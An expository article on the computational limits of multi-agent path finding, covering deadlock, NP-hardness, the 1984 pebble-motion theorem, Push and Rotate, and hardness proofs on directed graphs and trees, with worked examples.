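# Computational limits on guaranteeing collision-free coordination among many autonomous agents

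## What a guarantee of collision-free coordination promises

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of moving several agents through a shared space, each from its own start to its own goal, without collisions. The agents may be warehouse robots, aircraft under tow or delivery drones. A well-known precursor is the sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap in a four-by-four frame. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a general version of that puzzle in which pebbles move one at a time on a network. In MAPF, many agents can move at once. Much of the current interest in it comes from warehouses, where fleets of robots carry goods around the same floor.

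Several versions of MAPF are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Whether this prevents anyone from guaranteeing the safety of a large fleet, as people often conclude, depends on what the guarantee covers. An operator may want a guarantee that robots never collide, that every robot eventually reaches its destination, or that they all get there quickly. The first can be guaranteed without the other two.

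### The model

An instance of MAPF starts from a graph, which is a set of places (vertices) and links between them (edges). On a warehouse floor, the vertices are usually square cells, and the edges join neighbouring cells. Each agent has a start vertex and a goal vertex. Time runs in steps, and in each step an agent either waits or moves along one edge. A plan lists each agent's position at every step until it reaches its goal.

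In a valid plan, no two agents occupy the same vertex at the same time, and no two cross the same edge in opposite directions during the same step, since they would have to drive through each other. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), who set out to unify the field's vocabulary in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, call this second kind of collision a swapping conflict, while Geft (2026) calls it an edge conflict in *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees*. In Geft's version, as in much of the field, an agent may enter a vertex in the same step that another leaves it, so a column of robots can move off together.

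The model also needs a rule for agents that have arrived. In most research they stay at their goals and become obstacles for agents still moving. In other work they disappear, like cars that have driven out of a junction.

Researchers score plans by three measures. If $\tau_i$ is the step at which agent $i$ reaches its goal for good, the makespan is $\max_i \tau_i$, the time when the last agent arrives. The flowtime, or sum of costs, is $\sum_i \tau_i$. The total distance counts the edges that all agents travel and ignores waiting. In warehouses, a robot that completes one job gets another. For this "lifelong" version of the problem, the usual measure is throughput, which *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) defines as the average number of completed tasks per time step.

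In this model, every action takes exactly one step and every agent occupies exactly one vertex, so, as Stern and colleagues point out, the robots have no volume or shape and move at constant speed. The model also leaves out delays and breakdowns unless extra rules are added for them.

### One swap, two plans

Bentert, Eiben and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Multiple Agents Below the Sum of Distances*, work through an example small enough to follow by hand. The graph is a path a-b-c-d with one extra vertex, e, attached to b like a lay-by on a narrow road. Agent R1 wants to go from a to d, and agent R2 from d to a. If both set off at once and keep going, they meet head-on on the edge between b and c. In this version of the problem, agents vanish on arrival and may enter the graph late. A dash means the agent is not on the graph.

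| Time step | In turn: R1 | In turn: R2 | Using e: R1 | Using e: R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | – | a | d |
| 1 | b | – | b | c |
| 2 | c | – | e | b |
| 3 | d (arrives) | – | b | a (arrives) |
| 4 | – | d | c | – |
| 5 | – | c | d (arrives) | – |
| 6 | – | b | – | – |
| 7 | – | a (arrives) | – | – |

Going one after the other takes 7 steps. Each agent needs three, and there is one in between because R2 cannot appear at d until R1 has disappeared from it. With the lay-by, R1 moves into e while R2 passes, and both finish after 5 steps. No plan is faster. If neither agent uses e, they need the same three edges in opposite directions, so one must be gone before the other enters, which takes 7 steps. Using e adds two moves to the three an agent needs anyway, for a total of at least 5.

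The makespan falls from 7 to 5 and the flowtime from 10 (3 + 7) to 8 (5 + 3), but the total distance rises from 6 edges to 8. Which plan is best therefore depends on the objective, and a result about one objective may not hold for another.

The 7-step plan also depends on the vanishing rule. If R2 were at d from the start and agents stayed on the graph after arriving, R1 could not go first. The 5-step plan works whether agents vanish or stay.

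### What standing still achieves

If e is removed, two robots that enter the corridor from opposite ends meet in the middle, R1 at b and R2 at c, each with its goal behind the other. Both stop. They will never collide while they stay there, so collision-freedom holds, just as it would for a fleet with its power switched off. But neither robot will ever reach its goal, so progress and efficiency both fail.

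Working planners can produce this standoff even when there is a way round. Many look only a few steps ahead to save computing time. *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) describes two agents face to face, with their goals on opposite sides and a detour open to each. In this example, the planner must look at least three steps ahead to send one agent round the top and the other round the bottom. With a shorter window, it leaves both waiting, because waiting adds less to the flowtime than a longer path would.

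The corridor standoff is a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another in a circle and none can move. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, adopts four conditions that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971 for computer programs competing for resources. All four must hold for a deadlock, and in the corridor they do. Only one robot fits on a vertex (mutual exclusion). Each robot keeps its vertex while it waits for the next one (hold and wait). Nobody can take a vertex from the robot standing on it (no preemption). R1 waits for R2's vertex while R2 waits for R1's (circular wait). Removing any one condition breaks the deadlock. For instance, a robot that backs out of the corridor gives up the vertex it was holding.

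Agents can keep moving without colliding and still never reach their goals, a failure called livelock. Müller gives the example of two storage machines that need the same shelf slot. Each detects the other and retreats, then both try again, repeating the cycle endlessly. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) describes a similar failure in which two agents push each other back and forth without getting closer to their goals.

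In computer science, collision-freedom is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, while progress is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A collision happens at a particular step, so software can check each step for collisions before the robots take it. A failure of progress does not happen at a particular step, because a robot that has not arrived yet may still arrive, and no check on a single step can show that it will.

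*Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (Sanjay and Li, 2026) presents PUSH, a planner that handles up to 10,000 agents that keep receiving new goals. At every moment, each agent holds a short path that doesn't collide with any other agent's path. Each agent's first path is an order to wait in place. When PUSH finds no better path for an agent, the agent keeps its old one, with one more wait added at the end. From these properties, Sanjay and Li prove that the paths are collision-free at every step on any map.

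They need three further conditions to prove that every agent arrives. The agents that have gone longest without reaching a goal must get priority, tasks at the goal must take no time, and the graph must be biconnected, meaning that deleting any single vertex leaves it connected. The corridor is not biconnected, since deleting b cuts it in two. Sanjay and Li measured efficiency in simulation, where PUSH had higher throughput than the rival planners.

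### The vocabulary of hard problems

A problem counts as quickly solvable if it is in the class P, which means that some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. For an input of size $n$, the running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than $n^k$ for some fixed $k$. The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any algorithm can find one that fast. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* uses the example of factoring, where multiplying two primes to check an answer is easy but recovering them from a large product seems to be hard. The question "Is there a plan with makespan at most 5?" is also in NP, because a program can go through a proposed plan step by step and look for collisions, though finding the plan may take much longer.

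A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably more. Many puzzles and games are as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

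These labels describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, there is probably no single algorithm that is both fast and correct on every instance, but most instances may still be easy. Routing two robots through an empty hall, for example, is a trivial instance of MAPF.

An algorithm can also guarantee a plan that is within a stated factor of the best possible one. This factor, called the approximation ratio, limits how much worse the plan can be on any instance. With a ratio of 2 for makespan, a fleet that could finish in 5 steps finishes in at most 10. In the swap above, going in turn took 1.4 times as long as necessary, but the ratio has to cover the worst instance. With a hundred robots in a hundred separate aisles of equal length, the same policy takes about a hundred times as long as necessary.

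NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP. Most researchers think it does, but nobody had proved it by December 3, 2026, when Quanta Magazine described the question as open. Fortnow, who is convinced that the classes differ, wrote on the same day that the formal answer might not match the practical one. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing solvers work fine on the problems people care about.

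"NP-hard" also does not mean "takes exponential time", even if P and NP differ. Many results since 1999 had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of satisfying a logical formula, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The new 3-SAT algorithm is still far slower than polynomial, and it gives no faster method for some other hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest tour.

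### The argument against large fleets

The pessimistic view of large fleets rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It goes like this:

1. Coordinating a fleet is MAPF.
2. MAPF is NP-hard.
3. Nobody can reliably solve NP-hard problems for large inputs.
4. So nobody can guarantee that a large fleet is collision-free.

Step 1 models a building full of machines as a graph. Real robots have length and momentum and run late, and vehicles on a public road have different owners and no common planner. These differences could make the real task harder than MAPF. The real task could also be easier, because a warehouse's designer chooses the graph and can widen a corridor or add a lay-by.

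Step 2 has plenty of support, at least for finding optimal plans. Bentert and colleagues write that almost all variants of the problem are NP-hard, and *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) sets out nine variants and classes nearly all of them as NP-hard "to solve optimally". Geft proves that finding the best plan is NP-hard for each of the three objectives, even on trees, which are graphs without loops. But the same paper cites polynomial-time algorithms that find a plan, not necessarily the best one, for pebbles moving one at a time. Whether step 2 holds therefore depends on which of these tasks a guarantee of collision-freedom requires.

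Step 3 used to be close to common sense. A cartoon in Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook shows an employee telling the boss that he can't find a fast algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people. The moral was to give up looking for one. Fortnow rejects that moral in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), arguing that today's tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of such problems. He adds in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that hard instances rarely turn up unless one goes looking for them. But even rare failures matter to a guarantee. If a fleet replans every second and its planner fails once in a million attempts, it fails about every twelve days.

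That twelfth day shows the problem with step 4. The conclusion is about collisions, but step 2 is about the hardness of finding the best plan. To connect the two, the argument needs a reason why robots without the best plan, or without any plan, must collide instead of slowing down or stopping. The robots in the corridor could stop, but a car at speed needs room to stop, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air.

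## Whether a collision-free plan exists at all

A collision-free plan exists if all the agents can reach their goals without colliding, however long that takes. Computer scientists have known a fast way to check this for ordinary graphs since 1984. The problem becomes hard when edges run one way, when robots are too big for their vertices, or when robots move freely across a floor.

### The parity of the 15-puzzle

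The sliding puzzle with fifteen tiles is a coordination problem on a graph with 16 vertices. Each tile is an agent, and only a tile next to the gap can move. A well-known challenge is to swap tiles 14 and 15 and end with everything else, including the gap, back where it started. This is impossible, and it can be proved without searching through the puzzle's positions.

If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move takes the gap to a cell of the other colour, so the gap can return to its starting cell only after an even number of moves. Each move exchanges a tile with the gap, so any rearrangement that leaves the gap where it started consists of an even number of exchanges. Swapping only tiles 14 and 15 is a single exchange. No rearrangement can result from both an odd and an even number of exchanges, so no sequence of moves can swap those two tiles and leave everything else, including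 the gap, in its original place.

With the gap in its usual corner, the tiles of the 15-puzzle have about 1.3 trillion arrangements. The parity argument excludes half of these, and the player can reach all the others, as Goraly and Hassin (2010) recount in *Multi-color Pebble Motion on Graphs*. Despite the number of arrangements, a program can therefore easily tell whether one is solvable by counting the swaps needed to put the tiles in order, at most 14, and checking whether that count is even.

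In 1974 Wilson extended this result to biconnected graphs with one empty vertex. If the vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no neighbours match, as on a chessboard, the agents can reach half of the arrangements; otherwise they can reach all of them. De Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen list the exceptions in *Push and Rotate* (2014): plain rings, where agents can never overtake one another, and one particular graph with seven vertices.

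### The theorem of 1984

Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis showed how to determine whether a collision-free plan exists for any number of agents on any undirected graph. Their motivating example was a computer network in which each device has room for one packet of data and a packet can move only to an empty neighbour. *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, the Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications* (Kornhauser, 1984) proves that it takes only polynomial time to decide whether the agents can get from one arrangement to another. If they can, they need at most on the order of $n^3$ moves on a graph with $n$ vertices, and some graphs require that many.

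The method relies on a sequence of moves that makes three agents change places and leaves the rest where they were. In the 15-puzzle, moving the gap once round a two-by-two block takes four moves and puts each of the block's three tiles in another's place. On graphs with longer loops, the agents might shift round loop A, then round an overlapping loop B, then back round A and back round B. Most of the shifts cancel out, and a suitable combination displaces only three agents.

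Any three agents can change places, wherever they are. A planner brings them to the spot where the manoeuvre works, carries it out, and then reverses the moves that brought them there, which returns every other agent to where it started. Kornhauser shows that fewer than $n$ of these exchanges can produce any rearrangement that passes the parity test. Each exchange takes on the order of $n^2$ moves, so the total is at most on the order of $n^3$.

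Graphs with corridors need one more rule, because agents can't pass each other in a corridor. *Structural Origins of Cubic Complexity in Pebble Motion* (Nakamigawa and Sakuma, 2025) restates this rule. A corridor, which the paper calls an isthmus, is a chain of vertices with no side exits between its ends, and removing any vertex or edge of the chain would cut the graph in two. In a connected graph that is not a single ring and has at least two empty vertices, the agents can get from any arrangement to any other if and only if every corridor has fewer vertices than the graph has empty vertices. A corridor that is too long divides the graph into regions, which a program can check separately.

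The small graph from the first section, the path a-b-c-d with a lay-by e at b, illustrates the rule. Its only corridor consists of b and c. Two robots leave three vertices empty, so they can exchange places. A third robot leaves only two empty, and the robot nearest d can never get past the others, because when it reaches b, they occupy a and e, and it can only go back to c.

Without the lay-by, adding empty vertices to the path doesn't help, because the robots still can't pass each other. Di Nezza, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Pivot-and-Station Multi-Agent Path Finding*, give an example from automated storage. Two robots on a path must each visit a workstation at one end, after which they can park anywhere. The robot farther from the workstation can never reach it, however much of the path is free.

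Such layouts are uncommon. Di Nezza and colleagues note that grids, warehouses and similar layouts usually stay connected when any single edge is removed. A graph like that has no corridors in the sense of the 1984 rule, and unless it is a single ring, two empty vertices are enough to make every arrangement reachable. If the agents are interchangeable, a plan exists on every connected graph, even one with corridors, because two agents that meet head-on can swap goals.

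A cubic number of moves would still be a poor guarantee for a large floor, since a grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 vertices and $n^3$ is a trillion. Nakamigawa and Sakuma prove that plans get this long only when the number of empty vertices stays constant as the graph grows and a large share of the vertices lie on long loops without shortcuts. On a square grid with a few empty cells, the limit is on the order of $n^{1.5}$, which is a million for the same floor, ignoring constant factors. For trees, they prove a limit of order $n^2 \log n$. The 1984 paper had claimed a limit of order $n^2$, but its argument relied on an assumption that is false in general.

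All of this concerns agents that move one at a time, whereas MAPF lets many move at once. For a column of robots, this doesn't affect whether a plan exists, because they could also move one by one, starting from the front. But it does matter when robots fill a ring. Four robots on a square of four vertices can all advance together in MAPF, but none could move alone. Yu and Rus, in *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations*, give efficient tests for this case too, so it remains easy to decide whether a plan exists.

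Robotics researchers long overlooked the 1984 result. In 2012, Röger and Helmert pointed out in *Non-Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding is Solved (Since 1984)* that papers at leading conferences still described the question as open. They attributed this partly to Kornhauser's presentation of the algorithm, which readers had to piece together from a series of proofs.

### Push and Rotate, step by step

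De Wilde and colleagues wrote their algorithm, Push and Rotate, to fill that gap. It works on any connected graph with at least two empty vertices. If a plan exists, it finds one, and otherwise it reports that there is none. In outline, it does the following:

1. Divide the graph into regions. Start with the biconnected parts and with the junctions, where three or more edges meet. Merge any two of these that are at most $m-2$ edges apart, where $m$ is the number of empty vertices. Agents can change places within a region but not between regions.
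2. Work out which region each agent belongs to, once from the starting positions and once from the goals. If the answers differ for any agent, no plan exists.
3. Rank the regions. An agent that parks at the mouth of a corridor can shut in the agents behind it, so their region has to come first.
4. Pick an agent from the highest-ranking region that still has agents on the way, and move it along a shortest path to its goal. If an agent that hasn't had its turn is in the way, push it aside towards an empty vertex.
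5. If pushing fails, for example because the other agent has already arrived, swap the two. Take both to a junction, empty two of the neighbouring vertices, let them change places there, and then reverse all the other moves. The travelling agent has now advanced by one vertex, and the agent it passed is one vertex away from its goal.
6. Put the displaced agents back. If the traveller's path crosses itself, they stand in a ring, and rotating the ring by one vertex returns them to their goals. The algorithm returns the rest after the traveller arrives. If another agent is standing on a goal that a displaced agent needs, that agent travels next.

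Every turn adds an agent to those that have arrived, so the process ends. For $k$ agents, the running time and the number of moves are at most on the order of $n^5 k$ and $k n^3$, respectively. These bounds are polynomial but grow quickly with $n$. In practice the algorithm did much better. On a map from the computer game Baldur's Gate II with 13,765 vertices and up to 2,000 agents, the total number of moves was within a few percent of what the agents would need if they never got in each other's way.

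Luna and Bekris published a similar algorithm, Push and Swap, in 2011 and presented it as complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. De Wilde and colleagues found four flaws in it. For example, it ignored the corridor rule, and its swaps could set off further swaps that left agents two steps from their goals with no way to recover. In tests on random biconnected graphs, Push and Swap solved only a fraction of the instances, although all were solvable.

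### One-way edges

The 1984 method requires agents to step aside for a manoeuvre and then go back the way they came. If edges have directions, like one-way streets, an agent may be unable to go back. Nebel (2020) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard for directed graphs.

His proof converts any 3-SAT formula into a network of one-way roads on which all agents can arrive only if the formula has a solution. Tan and Bercher, in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* (2023), use a simpler network made of diamonds, one for each variable. In each diamond, the road enters at the left corner, splits towards the top and bottom corners, and rejoins at the right. An agent starts at the left corner and must reach the right one. The diamonds stand in a row, and a lead agent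 must drive through all of them to the far end.

When the lead agent comes up behind the waiting agent, the waiting agent must move to the top or bottom corner, and the lead agent passes through the other. The choice of corner represents setting the variable to true or false. The waiting agent can't go straight to its goal, because it would block the only road for every agent behind it.

The formula also contains conditions, such as "at least one of $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is true". Each condition has its own agent, with a road into the diamond of each of the condition's three variables. This agent must join the row behind the lead agent, and it can only enter through a corner that a waiting agent has left free. A corner is free if its variable has a value that satisfies the condition. If waiting agents occupy all three corners, the condition's agent cannot enter, and the waiting agents cannot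 move until it passes. So all the agents can arrive if and only if some choice of values satisfies every condition.

A waiting agent that picks the wrong corner can back out and try the other if the roads are two-way, but on one-way roads it gets only one attempt. Finding the right combination of choices is then as hard as solving the formula. Tan and Bercher prove that the problem remains this hard even if no roads cross and at most three meet at any point, so the difficulty does not depend on complicated junctions.

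One-way edges do no such harm if a robot can get from every vertex to every other by legal moves. Such a graph is strongly connected. Every move on it is part of a loop, so the agents on that loop can undo the move by carrying on round until they are back in their old positions. Nebel (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs*, calculates that undoing one move takes at most on the order of $n^2$ moves. That is expensive, but it lets agents travel against the arrows, and the 1984 method works again. Earlier researchers had proved this for strongly connected graphs that are also biconnected, with at least two vertices empty. Nebel's result covers all strongly connected graphs, however full they are. (Tan and Bercher list these graphs among the NP-complete cases, but Nebel's polynomial-time method overrides that.)

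In 2020 Nebel could not rule out that some solvable instances of the general one-way problem need exponentially long plans, which would have put the problem outside NP. He ruled this out in *The Small Solution Hypothesis for MAPF on Strongly Connected Directed Graphs* (2023). Deciding whether a plan exists on one-way graphs is therefore NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The designer of a floor with one-way lanes can avoid the hard case by making sure that there is a way back from everywhere a lane leads.

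### Robots wider than their vertices

In the standard model, a stationary robot blocks only one vertex. *Multi-Agent Path Finding For Large Agents Is Intractable* (Agafonov and Yakovlev, 2025) studies disk-shaped robots on a graph drawn in the plane, where a disk can overlap neighbouring vertices or an edge that another robot needs. The paper proves that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard in this setting, even though robots can traverse every edge in both directions.

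The proof also starts from 3-SAT. Each variable has a robot with two resting places, one for true and one for false. Each condition has a robot that must pass through one of three narrow spots, each too close to one of these resting places for disks to occupy both at once. Meanwhile, other robots block the way between the resting places so that no variable can change its value partway through. For a formula with three variables and one condition, the construction has 24 vertices and 8 robots.

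Robots can still undo their moves here, since any collision-free sequence of moves is also collision-free in reverse, but the vertices are no longer independent of one another. The corridor rule counts empty vertices, which works because any empty vertex is as useful as any other once the agents have shifted along. When robots overhang, an empty vertex may be unusable, depending on which robots are nearby. A version of Push and Rotate adapted for large robots runs in polynomial time, but Agafonov and Yakovlev note that it sometimes fails to find a plan when one exists.

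Their construction packs vertices very tightly. Some are one unit apart, while each robot's radius in units equals the number of conditions in the formula. Vertices in warehouse grids aren't packed this tightly. If all vertices are at least one robot's width apart, and every edge is at least that far from every vertex other than its endpoints, then disks that move one at a time can't collide. The task is then ordinary pebble motion, so the 1984 theorem applies. Agafonov and Yakovlev leave open whether the problem is easy on grids in general, or on graphs whose edges don't cross.

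### Objects on an open floor

Robots may also move as solid shapes across a floor instead of along a graph. In 1984 Hopcroft, Schwartz and Sharir studied what they called the warehouseman's problem, in which rectangles must be rearranged inside a rectangular room. They proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than any problem in NP. De Wilde and colleagues explain that confining the agents to a graph lowers the complexity.

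Any solvable pebble problem on an undirected graph has a plan of at most a constant times $n^3$ moves, which a computer can write down and check. Solid shapes can back up as well as pebbles can, but their plans, like those for moving parts in general, have no such limit on length. Kornhauser gives the example of a mechanical puzzle with pieces in rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers, where each move turns every ring by one place. With six rings, the puzzle has only 41 pieces, but they first return to their starting places together after 30,030 moves. A seventh ring, with 17 pieces, multiplies that number by 17. If rearranging a room can take this long, even a correct plan may be too long to check, let alone carry out.

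### Step 2 reconsidered

In the standard model of multi-agent path finding (MAPF), robots can travel both ways along every edge, and each robot occupies only its own vertex. Under these conditions, a program can decide in polynomial time whether every robot can reach its goal, and can then produce a plan if one exists. Step 2 of the argument against large fleets, that MAPF is NP-hard, is therefore false in this model if the robots only have to arrive eventually. It is true in general for some more realistic models, where the graph has one-way edges into places robots can't leave, where robots obstruct places they aren't standing on, or where solid objects share an open floor.

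These results cover every possible layout, but an operator needs a guarantee for only one. A warehouse designer can give every lane a return route and make the cells as wide as the robots. Guaranteeing progress then takes little computation, but nobody can redesign a city's streets this way for one fleet.

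## Why the best plan is hard to find

In the standard model, finding a collision-free plan is easy, but finding the best one is NP-hard, whether "best" means the lowest makespan, flowtime or total distance. Over four decades, researchers have proved this for simpler and simpler layouts, most recently for trees, where every agent has just one direct route. The main exception is when agents can take each other's goals.

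### From sliding puzzles to trees

Checking whether a sliding puzzle has a solution is easy, but finding the shortest solution is hard. In *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Geft and Halperin (2022) trace the first proof of this hardness to Goldreich, who showed in 1984 that the problem is NP-hard on general graphs with one empty vertex. Ratner and Warmuth later proved the same for square boards. With a single gap, only one tile can move at a time, so the number of moves measures both time and distance.

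The puzzle proofs don't settle the case where robots can move simultaneously. Surynek's *Abstract Path Planning for Multiple Robots* explains that parallel moves can shorten a plan so much that the constructions in those proofs no longer work. Surynek therefore needed a new proof, first published in outline in 2010, that finding the minimum makespan is NP-hard.

In 2013 Yu and LaValle extended the result to flowtime and total distance. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) gives simpler proofs and adds a fourth objective, the longest distance any one robot travels. Its proofs for makespan and flowtime turn a 3-SAT formula into a road network. Each variable has two parallel roads and a robot that must drive from the left end to the right end. Each condition in the formula also has a robot, which must get to the left and can join any of three roads, one for each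 variable in the condition.

If there are $m$ conditions, every robot needs at least $m+2$ steps. The problem is to decide whether they can all arrive in exactly that time, which requires that no robot waits. Each variable's robot takes one of its two roads, leaving only the other free for oncoming traffic. That choice sets the variable to true or false, and the robots can all arrive on time if and only if some combination of choices satisfies every condition. With four variables and three conditions, for example, seven robots must each arrive after five steps, for a flowtime of 35.

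Unlike on one-way roads, a robot that takes the wrong turning here can back out, but then it will be late.

Yu and LaValle also show that no two of the four objectives can always be optimised together. In one of their examples, three robots on a ring must all travel in the same direction. On a ring of 15 edges, they arrive after 11, 11 and 1 steps going clockwise, and after 4, 4 and 14 steps going anticlockwise. Clockwise gives the lower makespan (11 against 14), but anticlockwise gives the lower flowtime (22 against 23).

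These road networks contain crossings where the roads don't meet, which would require bridges on a flat floor. In *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, Yu (2015) proved that all four objectives remain NP-hard without such crossings. Banfi, Basilico and Amigoni (2017) proved that minimizing makespan or flowtime is also NP-hard on square grids with obstacles, and Geft and Halperin proved the same for total distance on grids with several empty cells.

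*Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Multi-Agent Path Finding on 2D Grids* (Geft, 2023) considers perfect plans, in which every agent follows a shortest path to its goal without waiting. Deciding whether such a plan exists on a grid is NP-hard, even if agents move in only three of the four directions, but a fast algorithm can decide it if they move in only two.

Many NP-hard problems on graphs become easy on trees, so trees were the natural place to look for an easier case. In 2023, Fioravantes and colleagues showed that planning remains NP-hard on trees when the goal is to minimize makespan. In 2026, Geft's *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees* and *Tree-MAPF* by Koyfman, Atzmon and colleagues independently extended this result to total distance and flowtime. Geft's proof is short enough to follow on a small example.

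### A loop of three rules

The proof starts from the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is to delete as few edges as possible from a graph with one-way edges so that no loops remain. An edge from A to B can stand for the rule "A before B". No order satisfies all the rules in a loop, so the task is to drop as few rules as possible so that some order satisfies the rest. The problem is NP-hard even if at most three edges meet at each vertex. The smallest case that matters here has three rules: A before B, B before C, and C before A. Dropping any one of them is enough.

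Geft first translates such rules into a problem about stacks. Each move transfers the top object of one stack to the top of another, and the aim is to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. Each vertex of the graph becomes an object that starts at the bottom of one stack and must end at the bottom of another.

Each edge adds two objects and one stack. For the edge from A to B, the objects are lid B and cap A. Lid B starts on top of B and must end in the edge's stack. Cap A starts in the edge's stack and must end on top of A, once A has reached its goal. The loop of three rules gives nine objects and twelve stacks, including three spare stacks. The table lists each stack's contents from bottom to top.

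| Stack | At the start | At the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start A | A, lid A | empty |
| Start B | B, lid B | empty |
| Start C | C, lid C | empty |
| Edge A→B | cap A | lid B |
| Edge B→C | cap B | lid C |
| Edge C→A | cap C | lid A |
| Goal A | empty | A, cap A |
| Goal B | empty | B, cap B |
| Goal C | empty | C, cap C |
| Three spares | empty | empty |

Every object must move at least once, so no plan has fewer than nine moves. In a plan with exactly nine, each object would go straight to its goal. B could not move until lid B was off, lid B could not go to its goal until cap A had left, and cap A could not go to its goal until A was there. So A would have to move before B. By the same reasoning, B would have to move before C, and C before A, which is impossible. Ten moves are enough:

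1. Lid A goes to a spare stack.
2. A goes to its goal.
3. Cap A goes on top of A.
4. Lid B goes to the stack that cap A has left.
5. B goes to its goal.
6. Cap B goes on top of B.
7. Lid C goes to the stack that cap B has left.
8. C goes to its goal.
9. Cap C goes on top of C.
10. Lid A goes from the spare stack to the stack that cap C has left.

Only lid A moves twice. Stopping in the spare stack lets A move before C, which amounts to dropping the rule "C before A". The total is 10 moves, with 3 for the vertices, 6 for the edges and 1 for the dropped rule.

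The same count works for any graph. A graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges gives $n+2m$ objects. If deleting $\ell$ edges removes every loop, then $n+2m+\ell$ moves are enough, because only the lids of the deleted edges need to stop in a spare stack.

Conversely, in any plan with $n+2m+\ell$ moves, at most $\ell$ objects move more than once. If we delete the edges those objects belong to, the lid and cap of each remaining edge move only once, so the rule for that edge holds for the last moves of its two vertices. Ordering the vertices by their last moves therefore satisfies all the remaining rules, so no loop is left. The minimum number of moves thus gives the minimum number of edges to delete, so a fast algorithm for stacks would also solve minimum feedback arc set.

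### From stacks to robots

Geft converts the stack problem into a robot problem by turning each stack into a corridor and joining the top ends of the corridors at one central vertex. The result is a star of paths, one of the simplest kinds of tree. Robots can't pass each other in a corridor, so the last one in is the first one out, as in a stack. Only one robot at a time can be at the centre, so each passage through the centre corresponds to one move between stacks.

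In the example, the robots queue near the centre. Lid A enters the centre at step 1. At step 2 it drives into a spare corridor, while A takes its place. Each time a robot leaves the centre, the next one enters, and any robots behind it move up. The tenth robot to enter leaves the centre at step 11, so ten moves between stacks become a plan with makespan 11.

No plan takes fewer than 11 steps. The centre is empty at the start, so at most nine robots can drive out of it in 10 steps. A plan with makespan 10 would therefore give a nine-move solution for the stacks, but no such solution exists. In general, the stacks have a solution with $M$ moves if and only if the robots have a plan with makespan $M+1$.

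A similar star works for total distance, because a robot that steps into a spare corridor and comes back travels two extra edges. The same number of detours can produce different flowtimes, however, because an early detour delays more of the robots waiting to pass the centre than a late one does. For flowtime, Geft therefore adds a long queue of robots that can't finish until the others have passed, so that each detour delays the whole queue by a step, whenever it happens.

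Each robot here has only one direct route, so the plan has to settle only the order in which the robots pass the centre and which of them step aside. Koyfman and colleagues prove that, on a tree, a fast algorithm can decide whether all the robots can keep to their shortest paths and avoid collisions just by waiting, without any stepping aside. Geft gives a similar argument in which the algorithm works out which robots must go before others and looks for a loop in those constraints. But when many loops overlap, one detour may break several of them, and finding the smallest set of detours that breaks them all is hard.

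Koyfman and colleagues base their own hardness proof on 3-SAT, but the answer again depends on the order of moves. Each variable has an agent that blocks the junction between two side branches. The agent must move into one branch so that traffic can use the other, and later switch branches. The branch it enters first represents true or false, and the limit on total distance lets it switch only once. They conclude that bottlenecks alone can make the problem hard, even if the graph has no loops or alternative routes.

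For large fleets, Yu recommends changing the layout so that robots travelling in opposite directions share fewer paths, just as highways and elevated intersections separate streams of cars.

### Agents that can take any goal

Interchangeable agents never need to pass each other head-on, because they can swap goals instead. As a result, finding a plan that minimizes makespan or total distance is no longer computationally hard. *Multi-agent Path Planning and Network Flow* (Yu and LaValle, 2012) shows how to find such a plan by treating the agents as a flow through a network.

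The method copies the graph once for every time step. Each vertex at step $t$ is linked to the same vertex at step $t+1$, which represents waiting, and to its neighbours at step $t+1$, which represents moving. In this time-expanded network, an agent's plan is a path from its start in the first copy to a goal in the last one.

One unit of flow enters at each start, one unit leaves at each goal, and at most one unit can pass through any vertex in any copy. Computer scientists have had fast methods for finding the largest flow through a network since the 1950s. If all the capacities are whole numbers, these methods can find a largest flow made of whole units. If the largest flow equals the number of agents, each unit traces one agent's path, and no two agents are at the same vertex at the same time. If the flow is smaller, no plan with that makespan exists.

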